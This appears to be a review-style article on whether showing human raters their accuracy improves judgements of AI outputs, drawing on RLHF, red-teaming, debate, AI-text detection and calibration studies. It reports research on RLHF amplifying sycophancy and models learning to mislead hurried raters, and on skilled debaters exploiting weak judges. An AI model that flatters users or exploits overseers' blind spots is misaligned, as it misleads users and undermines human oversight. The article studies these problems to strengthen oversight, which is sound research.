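# Giving human raters feedback on their own accuracy when judging AI outputs

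## What does giving raters feedback on their accuracy involve?

Companies and researchers that build AI systems depend on people to judge what the systems produce. A *rater* is anyone whose judgement of an AI output is recorded and used. A rater might pick the better of two chatbot replies, decide whether a reply is dangerous, or read two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question and work out which is right.

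Raters are often wrong, and often do not know when. Giving them feedback on their accuracy means mixing items with known correct answers into their work, marking their judgements on those items, and showing them the results. This might improve their judgement. Even if it doesn't, it might teach them how far to trust their judgement, which is sometimes useful. Few researchers have run direct trials on people who judge AI outputs, so much of the evidence comes from related work such as forecasting and medical image labelling.

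### Where a rater's mistakes end up

Annotators do most of the rating. An annotator marks a reply as correct or incorrect, scores it on a scale, or says which of two replies is better. Developers use the comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, a program that scores replies to predict which one a person would prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce more high-scoring replies. An annotator's mistake reaches the language model through the reward model, and the adjustment can amplify it.

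Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on human preferences can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's false belief. Developers usually fit a reward model on the assumption that people prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. If annotators pick the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time, the fitted gap in score is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in favour of agreement. After optimisation, the language model gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. If the model used to agree half the time, and replies of the same type all score alike, then at $\beta=5$ it agrees 88% of the time, compared with the annotators'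 60% preference for agreement.

That sum is idealised, and so is the theory, which assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. But Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score actual replies to test questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. On roughly 30 to 40% of these questions, the replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The researchers suggest that annotators might favour agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Showing annotators the correct answer directly addresses the shared misconception, but it is less obvious that it would change a preference for supportive replies.

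Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the same route in more general terms. Developers want correct answers, but they collect the approval of hurried people and train models to please a reward model, a program that imitates that approval, so the people's weaknesses pass into the training signal. In their question-answering task, raters with three minutes per question misjudged about four answers in ten even before RLHF. Their main finding, that RLHF made models more convincing without making them more accurate, is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found that the training code cut the source stories so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer held enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never saw the story.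 They re-ran one setting with this problem fixed and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Collecting more votes per item helps with careless slips, which tend to cancel, but not with errors that raters share. If each rater is right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. Raters who are right 40% of the time, for example, make a panel that is right 35% of the time. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report that students missed 51% of cancerous blood cells when these made up only a tenth of the images, and that majority votes of seven students missed more. In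 their field experiment, one set of pooled labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image-recognition networks trained on those labels missed 24%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session also skew the labels, and that the skew persists through training.

A red-teamer tries to get a model to produce something harmful, then judges whether the attack worked. Researchers combine these judgements into an attack success rate and use it to compare models, so a red-teamer's misjudgements distort the evaluation. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same replies from two of Meta's Llama models. One evaluator put the success rate at 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one. Another put it at 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the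 ranking, though only this second difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Human misjudgements change the rate in the same way, and 13 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used human annotation. While labelling replies themselves, they also noticed that people can apply a criterion only to what they can check. A programmer can tell whether a snippet of code would work but may believe an invented fact about a country they know nothing about.

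In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), red-teamers rated their own success on a five-point scale, and reviewers who rated the attacks afterwards showed little agreement. This is a problem for feedback as well as measurement, because nobody can mark a judgement right or wrong until people agree on what counts as right.

A debate judge follows two debaters who defend opposite answers to a question that the judge could not settle alone, and decides whom to believe. Debate is one form of *scalable oversight*, which aims to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. The plan is to train AI debaters to win, so a judge who believes a false argument rewards the debater for making it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn of the same danger in ordinary RLHF in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. If annotators cannot tell true outputs from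 false ones, they argue, training produces models that merely sound truthful.

### The feedback loop

The field experiment by Epping and colleagues ran on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical and scientific data. It shows a working feedback loop in unusual detail, although the images being labeled are not AI outputs.

After eight practice images, each contestant saw a series of white blood cells and judged whether each was a blast, an immature cell that can signal cancer. A third of the images were *scored items* (often called gold items), for which the organisers already knew the correct answer. The software mixed these at random with the other images, which stood in for the real work. Some contestants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. After each scored item, contestants immediately saw the correct answer,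 and slider users also saw a score based on how close their probability was to it. Contestants got no feedback on the other images. A leaderboard ranked contestants on the scored items alone, with prizes ranging from $30 for first place to $1 for eighth to twelfth. Contestants had to complete at least 200 images to qualify.

The scored items both teach contestants and measure their accuracy. The organisers can also use them for *recalibration*, which means correcting a person's stated probabilities afterwards with a formula. Recalibration improves the labels without changing how the rater judges, so it is more an alternative to feedback than a form of it.

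### What the rater sees

*Outcome feedback* is the simplest kind, in which the rater learns the correct answer after each item. Raters can see which items they got wrong, but not why. To learn how confident they should be, they have to remember and tally their results over many items.

*Calibration feedback* shows raters how often they were right at each level of confidence they stated. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, built an interface for people who had to guess a person's income from a profile. After a batch of 20 guesses, it displayed their overall accuracy beside their average confidence, with a plain-language verdict, such as that they tended to be over-confident. It then split the guesses into five bands of confidence and plotted accuracy against confidence in each, next to the line a well-calibrated person would follow.

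The same interface also labelled each guess as it came in: "over-confident" for a confident error, "under-confident" for a hesitant success, and "match" otherwise. A single label can mislead, because a person who says 90% and is right nine times in ten is well calibrated, yet the software will still label them over-confident on the item they miss. Only a long run of items can reveal miscalibration. A rater who is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time by chance. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment with 300 novices on the blood-cell task, notes that training programmes often need 100 or more trials before they can estimate a person's miscalibration at all.

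A *track record* is coarser feedback that summarizes a rater's past results over many scored items. After every 50 cells, the novices in that experiment saw what chance of a bonus their answers would have earned them.

*Explanations of errors* also tell raters why an answer was wrong. On a question like whether a reply is empathetic, raters would learn very little from being told only that they were wrong. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to deluded or distressed users, annotators scored AI replies for safety and empathy. Before they started, they worked through several examples that other people had already annotated, and after each one they received the correct answer with a written justification.

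*Rankings* show raters how their accuracy compares with that of their peers. A rank can motivate raters, but it doesn't show them which judgements to change, and it can improve just because other raters got worse.

Real feedback systems rarely use only one kind of feedback. DiagnosUs combines correct answers with a ranking and cash. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debate study learned the correct answer after each debate and competed on a leaderboard, but their hourly pay did not depend on their score. Ma and colleagues provided both item-by-item results and a summary, reasoning that people who see only single results remember the latest few, while people who see only a summary cannot tell which items they got wrong. Combining kinds of feedback is sensible, but a gain under such a system does not show which part produced it.

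### Measuring what changed

*Accuracy* is the share of judgements that are correct. It is easy to understand but can greatly overstate a rater's ability. If nine replies in ten are harmless, a rater who calls every reply harmless is 90% accurate but never identifies a harmful one. This rater lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell true from false or good from bad, regardless of stated confidence.

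*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. Among all the judgements to which a well-calibrated rater attaches 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The common summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ judgements into $M$ bands by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of judgements in it:

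$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(B_m)-conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* depends on both accuracy and confidence. It is the average squared difference between the rater's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not. Lower is better. Suppose a rater is right on 7 of 10 items and says 90% every time. Each correct answer adds $(1-0.9)^2=0.01$ and each error adds $(0-0.9)^2=0.81$, so the score is $(0.07+2.43)/10=0.25$. If the rater had made the same three errors but said 70% every time, each correct answer would add 0.09 and each error 0.49, for a score of 0.21.

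The Brier score splits into three parts, following a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Group the judgements by stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number in group $k$, $f_k$ the probability stated there, $o_k$ the share that came true, and $\bar{o}$ the share that came true overall. Then

$$Brier=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

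Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the stated probabilities separate cases that turn out differently, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the score a person would get by stating the overall rate every time. Here is how the parts change for the rater above and for two improved versions of that rater, where "came true" means that the rater's answer was correct.

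| Ten judgements | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, says 90% every time | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 7 right, says 70% every time | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 7 right, says 100% on four (all right) and 50% on six (three right) | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 9 right, says 90% every time | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

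The rater who says 70% throughout has learned how accurate they are overall. The rater who says 100% on some items and 50% on others has learned which of their answers to trust. That is much more useful to whoever uses the labels, because someone else can check the six answers given at 50%. Neither rater has become more accurate, unlike the rater in the last row, who ends up well calibrated without changing their stated confidence.

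These parts may not be comparable across studies, because researchers can record either the probability that the rater's answer is correct or the probability that the item is, say, a true claim. For a yes-or-no question, both methods give the same total but divide it differently among the parts. If the same rater judges ten true claims and ten false ones, getting seven of each right and being 90% sure throughout, the second method gives an uncertainty of 0.25, which depends only on the mix of claims, and a resolution and reliability of 0.04 each. Resolution here reflects how well the rater distinguishes true claims from false ones.

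*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* shows that novices can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. Its participants began about 70% accurate, yet almost half their answers were probabilities of 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. One group then practised alongside an AI that displayed cautious probabilities. That group's reliability score improved from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the two groups that saw more certain displays did not become better calibrated. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, so reporting accuracy alone would have missed the difference between them.

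Scoring also changes behaviour once raters see the score or are paid according to it. Under the Brier score, a rater who has a 70% chance of being right does best on average by saying 70%. Ad hoc schemes can easily remove this incentive to report confidence honestly. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, against $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. A rater who felt 75% sure could expect $3.50 for saying so and $7 for claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues knew that the scheme discouraged raters from admitting doubt, and they warn readers against treating the stated confidences as true probabilities.

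### Why oversight researchers asked

The question reached AI safety through Irving and Askell's essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written when they worked at OpenAI. They argued that any method that teaches an AI system human values by asking people questions depends on how well people answer, and that researchers can study this without AI by having humans play the debaters. They suspected that debate would correct the biases and extend the reasoning of a judge above some threshold of ability, but that skilled debaters would learn to exploit the weaknesses of a judge below it. They called this an intuition and said nobody knew which side of the threshold people fall on.

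Irving and Askell drew their hope from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Careful practice improved their skill, and even brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters one to two years later. Irving and Askell proposed a similar search for "superjudges". They asked how skilled people are as judges by default, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad, and whether training, such as practice and tournaments, makes people better. They also wanted judges to be calibrated about the limits of their own knowledge, so that developers could stop AI systems from appearing to answer questions that no human could check.

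Irving and Askell acknowledged in their essay that the analogy has a weakness. Forecasters eventually find out what happened, but debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth. If developers had such a source, they would train on it directly. Irving and Askell therefore suggested starting with questions to which the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, which is the same principle that scored items use. What judges learn from these questions helps with oversight only if it transfers to questions that nobody can mark, and the essay lists that transfer among the things still to be tested.

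## Do people judge AI outputs more accurately once they are told when they were wrong?

Researchers have tested feedback most directly on the narrow question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The experimenter always knows the answer to this question, as Irving and Askell advised. In the best trial so far, people who were told after each attempt whether they were right reached 65% accuracy, compared with 55% for people who were not told. Other trials found smaller gains or none. Judging whether an AI's answer is true is a different task, and the closest trial of it had a more mixed result.

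### A trial with 254 Czech readers

For *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) took human-written Czech texts from a collection spanning many genres. They gave the first 500 words of each to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to continue in the same style. They trimmed the model's continuation and the original one to about 100 words each, producing 672 pairs on matching topics.

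Their 254 participants were native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, mostly university-educated. Each saw 17 random pairs of texts and said which text was easier to read, which one a human had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw after each pair whether they had been right, with both texts labelled, while the other saw their results only at the end. Both groups received only outcome feedback, without explanations or hints about what to look for.

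The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4 to 67.8%), while the group without it was right 55.4% of the time (52.0 to 58.7%), not much better than tossing a coin. If the two groups are treated as independent, the gain is between about 5 and 14 percentage points.

Those averages cover the whole session, including the first few pairs, when the feedback group had had little chance to learn. To see the learning itself, Milička and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each group. In simplified form, it treats the chance $p$ of a correct answer on trial $t$ as

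$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+bt$$

where $a$ stands for everything else in the model, such as the participant's age and the style of the texts, and $b$ shows how fast people improve. With feedback, $b$ was 0.053 (interval 0.027 to 0.079). Without it, $b$ was −0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Over 16 further pairs, a coefficient of 0.053 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{16\times 0.053}$, or about 2.3. Someone who started at 55% accuracy, which is odds of 1.22 to 1, would finish at odds of 2.85 to 1, or 74%. With the interval around the coefficient, the final accuracy could be from 65% to 81%. The real data are less smooth than the formula. Milička and colleagues caution that a steep early rise may be noise, but the feedback group stayed ahead throughout the second half of the session.

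Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong. Someone who can't tell the texts apart will get about half of them right, so a person who scores far below half has probably noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. No one in the feedback group was consistently wrong. Milička and colleagues presume that anyone who began with a backwards strategy dropped it after being corrected.

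Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. But in the group without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they were (coefficient −0.14 per step on the scale, interval −0.23 to −0.04), and when they chose the highest level they were right less than half the time. Feedback removed this pattern, but it is less certain that it made confidence a useful guide to accuracy. When they felt sure, people in the feedback group did much better than those in the other group, but the coefficient linking confidence to accuracy within the feedback group was 0.09 and could still be zero.

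### What the feedback corrected

The clearest change concerned readability. Participants in both groups found the AI's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Someone who always made that assumption would be right in only about 30% of pairs.

Feedback weakened, but did not remove, participants' assumption that the more readable text was written by a human. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about 7.9 times as high when participants found the human text more readable as when they didn't. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4. Both figures cover the whole session, so the second includes early trials, before feedback had weakened the assumption.

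A participant who always guessed that a human wrote the text they found harder to read would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average. So most of the gain in this trial could have come from reversing one belief, that human text is easier to read, without any deeper understanding of how AI writes, though the trial can't show how much of it did.

Milička and colleagues also argue that feedback corrected beliefs about style. Without feedback, people did better when the AI's text was more static, more formal, more cohesive or wider-ranging in topic than the author's, which suggests that they expected AI to write that way. None of these four differences had a significant effect in the feedback group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two estimates are close.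 For formality, the coefficient was −0.33 without feedback and −0.28 with it. All four coefficients differ between the groups by less than two standard errors, whereas those for readability and confidence differ by at least two.

Feedback may also have made people try harder, since they knew they would be told after every pair whether they were right. But extra effort alone would not obviously change how much weight they put on readability, so at least part of the gain looks like learning.

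### Why other trials found less

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found that feedback did not make people better at recognizing AI-written profiles. They asked 1,000 people in the United States to judge whether each of 12 freelancers' profiles was written by AI. Half the profiles came from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained further on real profiles from the same website. Half the participants learned after every profile whether they had been right. They were right 51.2% of the time, no better than participants who got no feedback. In a parallel experiment with dating profiles, the researchers offered some participants a $3 bonus for getting at least 9 out of 12 right, but this didn't help either, and their accuracy was 51.6%.

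These participants also mistook grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs for signs of AI, when all three were more common in human profiles. They took first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human, but neither helped to tell human profiles from AI ones. Feedback could have corrected these beliefs, but it didn't.

One likely reason is that raters had few reliable cues to learn instead, mainly nonsense and repetition. Jakesch and colleagues had other people mark which profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, and found that a rule based on those marks alone correctly identified whether a person or an AI wrote a profile 58.8% of the time. A rater who applied that rule perfectly would have gained only seven or eight percentage points in accuracy.

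A weak cue is also hard to discover. Someone who tries a cue that is right 59% of the time has a 37% chance of seeing it fail on at least half of 12 profiles, and might reasonably drop it. A cue that is right 70% of the time, like the reversed readability rule, would fail on most of 17 pairs only about 4% of the time. The Czech participants also saw the two texts side by side, so they could compare them directly after each correction, while the American participants saw one profile at a time.

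Feedback may not help people predict an AI system's decisions if some of the explanations they learn from are wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this by having participants use a system's explanations to predict its decisions, with feedback on 20 training trials. When every explanation was correct, the group was reliably beating chance by the seventh trial. When 85% were correct, the group never clearly beat chance, and at 70% and 55% it stayed close to chance.

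The two older trials that researchers often cite in favour of training used models far less fluent than today's. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which players read a passage one sentence at a time. The passage began as human writing and usually switched to text from a language model, in most cases a version of GPT-2. Players had to spot the switch, earning five points for the exact sentence, one fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for guessing too early. At the end of each round, the game showed whether each sentence was human or machine-written.

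All the players therefore received outcome feedback, but only some of them improved. They came from two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence. One section got a fixed amount of course credit for half an hour of play, and their scores did not rise with the number of rounds they played (correlation −0.06). The other section earned credit in proportion to their score and received a detailed guide with annotated examples of typical machine errors, and their scores did rise (correlation 0.42). Dugan and colleagues changed the incentive and the guide together, so their effects can't be separated, although having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score in the exit survey. They also had no group without feedback. Still, seeing the right answer after each round was not enough to improve the scores of students who had no guide and whose credit did not depend on their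 score.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave raters much less feedback. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, to judge whether a human or GPT-3 had written each of five short texts. Untrained people were right 50% of the time. A second group first practised on three texts, seeing the correct answer and a short explanation of the clues after each guess, and was right 55% of the time. The overall gain was statistically significant, but it came mostly from stories (48% to 57%) and was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Accuracy was 52% with written advice alone and 53% with practice on pairs of texts, neither of which was a significant improvement.

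The three examples changed how people read the texts more than they improved accuracy. The share of people's stated reasons that concerned a text's content, rather than its grammar or style, doubled from 25% to 50%. People also became more certain. The share of verdicts that were "definitely" human or machine rose from about half to nearly two-thirds, far more than the gain in accuracy justified.

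These trials suggest that people judge more accurately after being told they were wrong if the items contain a fairly strong cue that they had misread or overlooked. An explanation or a guide can point them to the cue, but the Czech trial shows that people can sometimes find one without either.

### Experts whom nobody trained

Some people are very good at spotting AI text without taking part in a feedback programme. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read full articles of up to 1,000 words, half by journalists and half by AI models. On the first batch, the five freelancers who regularly used language models for writing or editing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only 3 or 4% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, including some the researchers had disguised by paraphrasing or "humanising"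 the AI's text, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. Four other annotators, who did not use language models for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles on the first batch but also flagged 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not far below the regular users' 4.4.

For comparison, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. People were correct about 59% of the time and improved by only 0.1 to 0.2% with practice, an effect the researchers call negligible.

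After one of their first five annotators turned out to be nearly perfect, Russell and colleagues recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Because they didn't pick their experts at random, their study shows that such people exist, but not that using a chatbot makes someone an expert. Milička and colleagues asked their participants how often they used AI and found no link with accuracy in either group.

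The two results can both be right. Milička and colleagues measured how often people used AI, not whether they used it for writing, and they tested short extracts that continued a human author's text. Experience with AI text also differs in whether the text is labelled. An editor who works on chatbot drafts all day knows which text came from the chatbot, so each draft is in effect a labelled example. The experts may therefore have had thousands of rounds of something close to feedback before the study began. Someone who scrolls past a mixture of human and AI posts gets no labels. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises research finding that more exposure to such a mixture does not improve detection and may make AI text seem more human. This explanation of the two results fits the evidence, but no trial has tested it by giving one group labelled AI text to edit for months.

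Experts needed feedback too. One of the five experts in the study by Russell and colleagues caught between 87 and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. When the articles came from a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, this expert caught 17%, and none once the o1-pro articles were humanised. The expert had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. Nobody told the annotators which articles they had got wrong, so this expert could not tell that the rule had stopped working. Feedback on a few articles from each new model would have exposed the problem.

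### From who wrote it to whether it is right

Raters usually know that an AI wrote the text they are judging, so they rarely need to work out who wrote it. Software can also detect AI text, and the two automatic detectors that Kalashnikova and colleagues tried were right 88% of the time, much more often than the study's human participants. The detection trials are useful to raters only if people learn in the same way when they judge what a text says.

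Feedback might help people judge whether AI outputs are correct in some of the ways it helps them detect AI text, because people come to both tasks with mistaken ideas about which features matter. A rater who assumes that a fluent, confident reply is probably correct makes much the same mistake as the Czech readers who took smooth prose for human prose. If the scored items included many fluent replies that were wrong, outcome feedback could weaken that assumption too. The detection trials make this plausible, but they did not test it.

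The main difference is that style repeats from one text to the next, while facts mostly don't. GPT-4o's stylistic patterns recur, so a correction on the third pair can help a rater with the fourth. But a reply that gives the wrong date for a treaty reads just like one that gives the right date, and learning the right date barely helps the rater judge the next reply, which might be about kidney disease. Raters could carry over a habit of checking, such as looking up every date or running code before approving it. Simple outcome feedback doesn't teach this habit, although someone might adopt it after a run of embarrassing errors.

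Judgements also differ in what makes an answer correct. Who wrote a text is a recorded fact, but whether a reply is safe depends on a policy, and whether one reply is better than another can depend on taste. Feedback on safety and quality judgements trains raters to agree with whoever set the answers, which is not the same as becoming more accurate, though it may be what a developer wants.

*A moral Turing test*, a study of how people respond to moral judgements written by AI, also provides direct evidence that detecting AI text and evaluating it are separate skills. Participants could tell the AI's judgements from human ones more often than chance, partly by looking for first-person language. Yet they tended to rate the quality of the AI's judgements favourably, even while rejecting the idea that an AI could be a moral agent. Clark and colleagues concluded from their own results that researchers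 should stop asking people how human a text seems and ask whether it is useful.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a rater's real task. Participants answered 30 short questions on science, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. People in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right. Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an AI assistant that argued for one of the two answers, and they could change their answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, always wrong, or right half the time, depending on the group. The fifth question measured how much participants now relied on the assistant, which could argue for either the right or the wrong answer regardless of its record.

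In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received feedback after each conversation quickly learned which assistants were reliable. They followed an assistant with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. People who received no feedback did not learn this. An assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time. In one experiment, the researchers varied the feedback and the assistant's record independently, and again the record made a difference only when people received feedback.

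This is a large effect from only four corrections, and the question was much closer to "is this AI output true?" than those in the detection trials. But people learned which assistant to trust, not how to tell a good argument from a bad one. In the first experiment, people who had come to trust a reliable assistant moved about 45 points of confidence towards its answer on the final question, and 46 points when that answer was false. Jones and colleagues found little sign that true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, except when participants were already confident of their own answer.

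Learning which chatbot to trust is very useful to an ordinary user choosing between two, but less useful to a rater, who may spend weeks judging the output of a single model that is usually right. Feedback of this kind would teach the rater to trust that model, but the rater most needs to catch the few replies that don't deserve that trust.

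## Does feedback teach people how confident to be?

Some kinds of feedback can make people less overconfident. Telling people whether each answer was right often doesn't change their calibration, and on easy tasks it can make calibration worse. Showing them how often they were right at each level of confidence works better, sometimes within a single session. But they mostly learn from this to be less sure in general. Learning which particular answers to doubt is much harder, and it is what people who use a rater's labels would most like the rater to know.

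Participants in these experiments answered quiz questions, estimated when works of art were made, guessed incomes or classified blood cells. Some saw an AI's predictions, but none were asked to judge an AI's output, so the results apply to raters only by analogy.

### Why single corrections say little about confidence

The essay *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of people who answer hundreds of questions, keep score, and discover that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure. Someone who sees the same results one at a time could easily miss this, because a correct answer is likely at either rate. A mistake is a stronger hint of overconfidence, but people who are right 80% of the time make mistakes too.

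Bayes' rule shows how slowly these hints add up. Suppose a rater starts out thinking that their true rate is as likely to be 65% as 80%. A mistake multiplies the odds in favour of 65% by 0.35/0.20, or 1.75, while a correct answer multiplies them by 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81. If the true rate is 65%, the logarithm of the odds rises with each answer by an average of

$$0.35\ln 1.75+0.65\ln 0.8125\approx 0.061$$

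Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes $\ln 20/0.061$, or about 49 answers, all given at 80% confidence. A rater who uses five confidence levels might need more than 200 scored items and would have to keep a separate count for each level.

People can learn the task itself much faster than they can learn how confident to be. When the Czech readers found out that the smoother of two texts came from the AI, they could look for smoothness in the next pair. Nothing they could see in the texts would show them that they were right, say, 65% of the time.

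Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that someone who knows how all previous events turned out should always expect to be calibrated, and they suggest that efforts to train people in calibration may be misplaced. But their argument concerns an ideal reasoner who makes consistent use of every past result, which is hard for a human rater to do during a labelling shift.

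Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, asked people to make fine visual judgements, such as comparing how far two lines were from a central marker, and to state how likely they were to be right. On difficult tasks, feedback after each response improved resolution, meaning that people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones more clearly, but it had no effect on calibration.

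Showing people a score after each answer may not help either. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 2025 experiment by Matthew Martin and David Mandel in which feedback with a "practical scoring rule" did not improve calibration. A scoring rule is a formula, like the Brier score, that turns a stated probability and an outcome into points.

One reason such feedback might fail is that luck can hide the benefit of better-calibrated confidence in a rater's Brier scores. For a rater who is right 70% of the time, saying 70% instead of 90% improves the average score by only 0.04, while single scores at 90% confidence are either 0.01 or 0.81. If the rater tried each way of answering on a separate run of items, the difference between the averages would mostly reflect luck until each run was about 420 items long, when the expected difference would be twice its standard error.

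Still, outcome feedback sometimes changes calibration. In *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, Petrusic and Baranski (1997) gave some people feedback after every response and others none, and varied how many of the judgements were hard. Feedback improved calibration when the task as a whole was hard, but made it worse when the task was easy. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* therefore overstates the evidence when it says that outcome feedback does not improve calibration. It cites the 1994 experiments but not these later ones.

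*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) suggests that outcome feedback changes people's confidence when it gives them an accurate idea of how well they are doing overall. It cites an experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, who gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. The people who were given their results were, if anything, slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who weren't were overconfident. In another experiment, by Lazar Stankov and John Crawford, feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were.

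If this explanation is right, the effect of outcome feedback on raters depends on what they expect and which scored items they see. A few unexpected bad results could make them more cautious. But if most of a chatbot's replies are plainly fine, a rater will see one success after another, which could make them overconfident when judging an unusual reply.

### What people learn from a tally

Calibration feedback shows people how often they were right at each level of confidence, so they don't have to keep track themselves. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants judged 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, they received a graph of their calibration and measures of their overall performance, and an experimenter discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes.

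Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. One session of 200 answers is about enough to reveal serious miscalibration, since it provides about 33 answers at each of six confidence levels if they are spread evenly. By the earlier calculation, someone who says 90% and is right 70% of the time needs about 20 answers at that level to detect the gap. Smaller gaps take more answers.

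Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the benefits of training carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgement and not at all to two others. Training raters on one sort of question may therefore not prepare them for another. For example, a rater who has learned to be cautious about trivia might still be overconfident about computer code.

The training also did not improve discrimination. Stone and Opel describe a similar result from an experiment in which George Benson and Dilek Önkal asked people to predict football games. Feedback on calibration made people less overconfident but no better at discriminating. Participants who saw their discrimination scores instead did not improve on any measure. People can learn from a poor discrimination score that they are bad at separating likely wins from unlikely ones, but not how to do it better.

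Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination need different training by running both kinds of training on the same task. They recruited 84 psychology students who knew little about art history and showed them 100 slides of artworks, five a minute. For each slide, students saw the names of two periods, such as medieval and Renaissance, and gave the probability that the work came from the later one. Half the slides were hard and half were easy. In a preliminary test, about 60% of people had dated the hard slides correctly, compared with about 80% for the easy ones.

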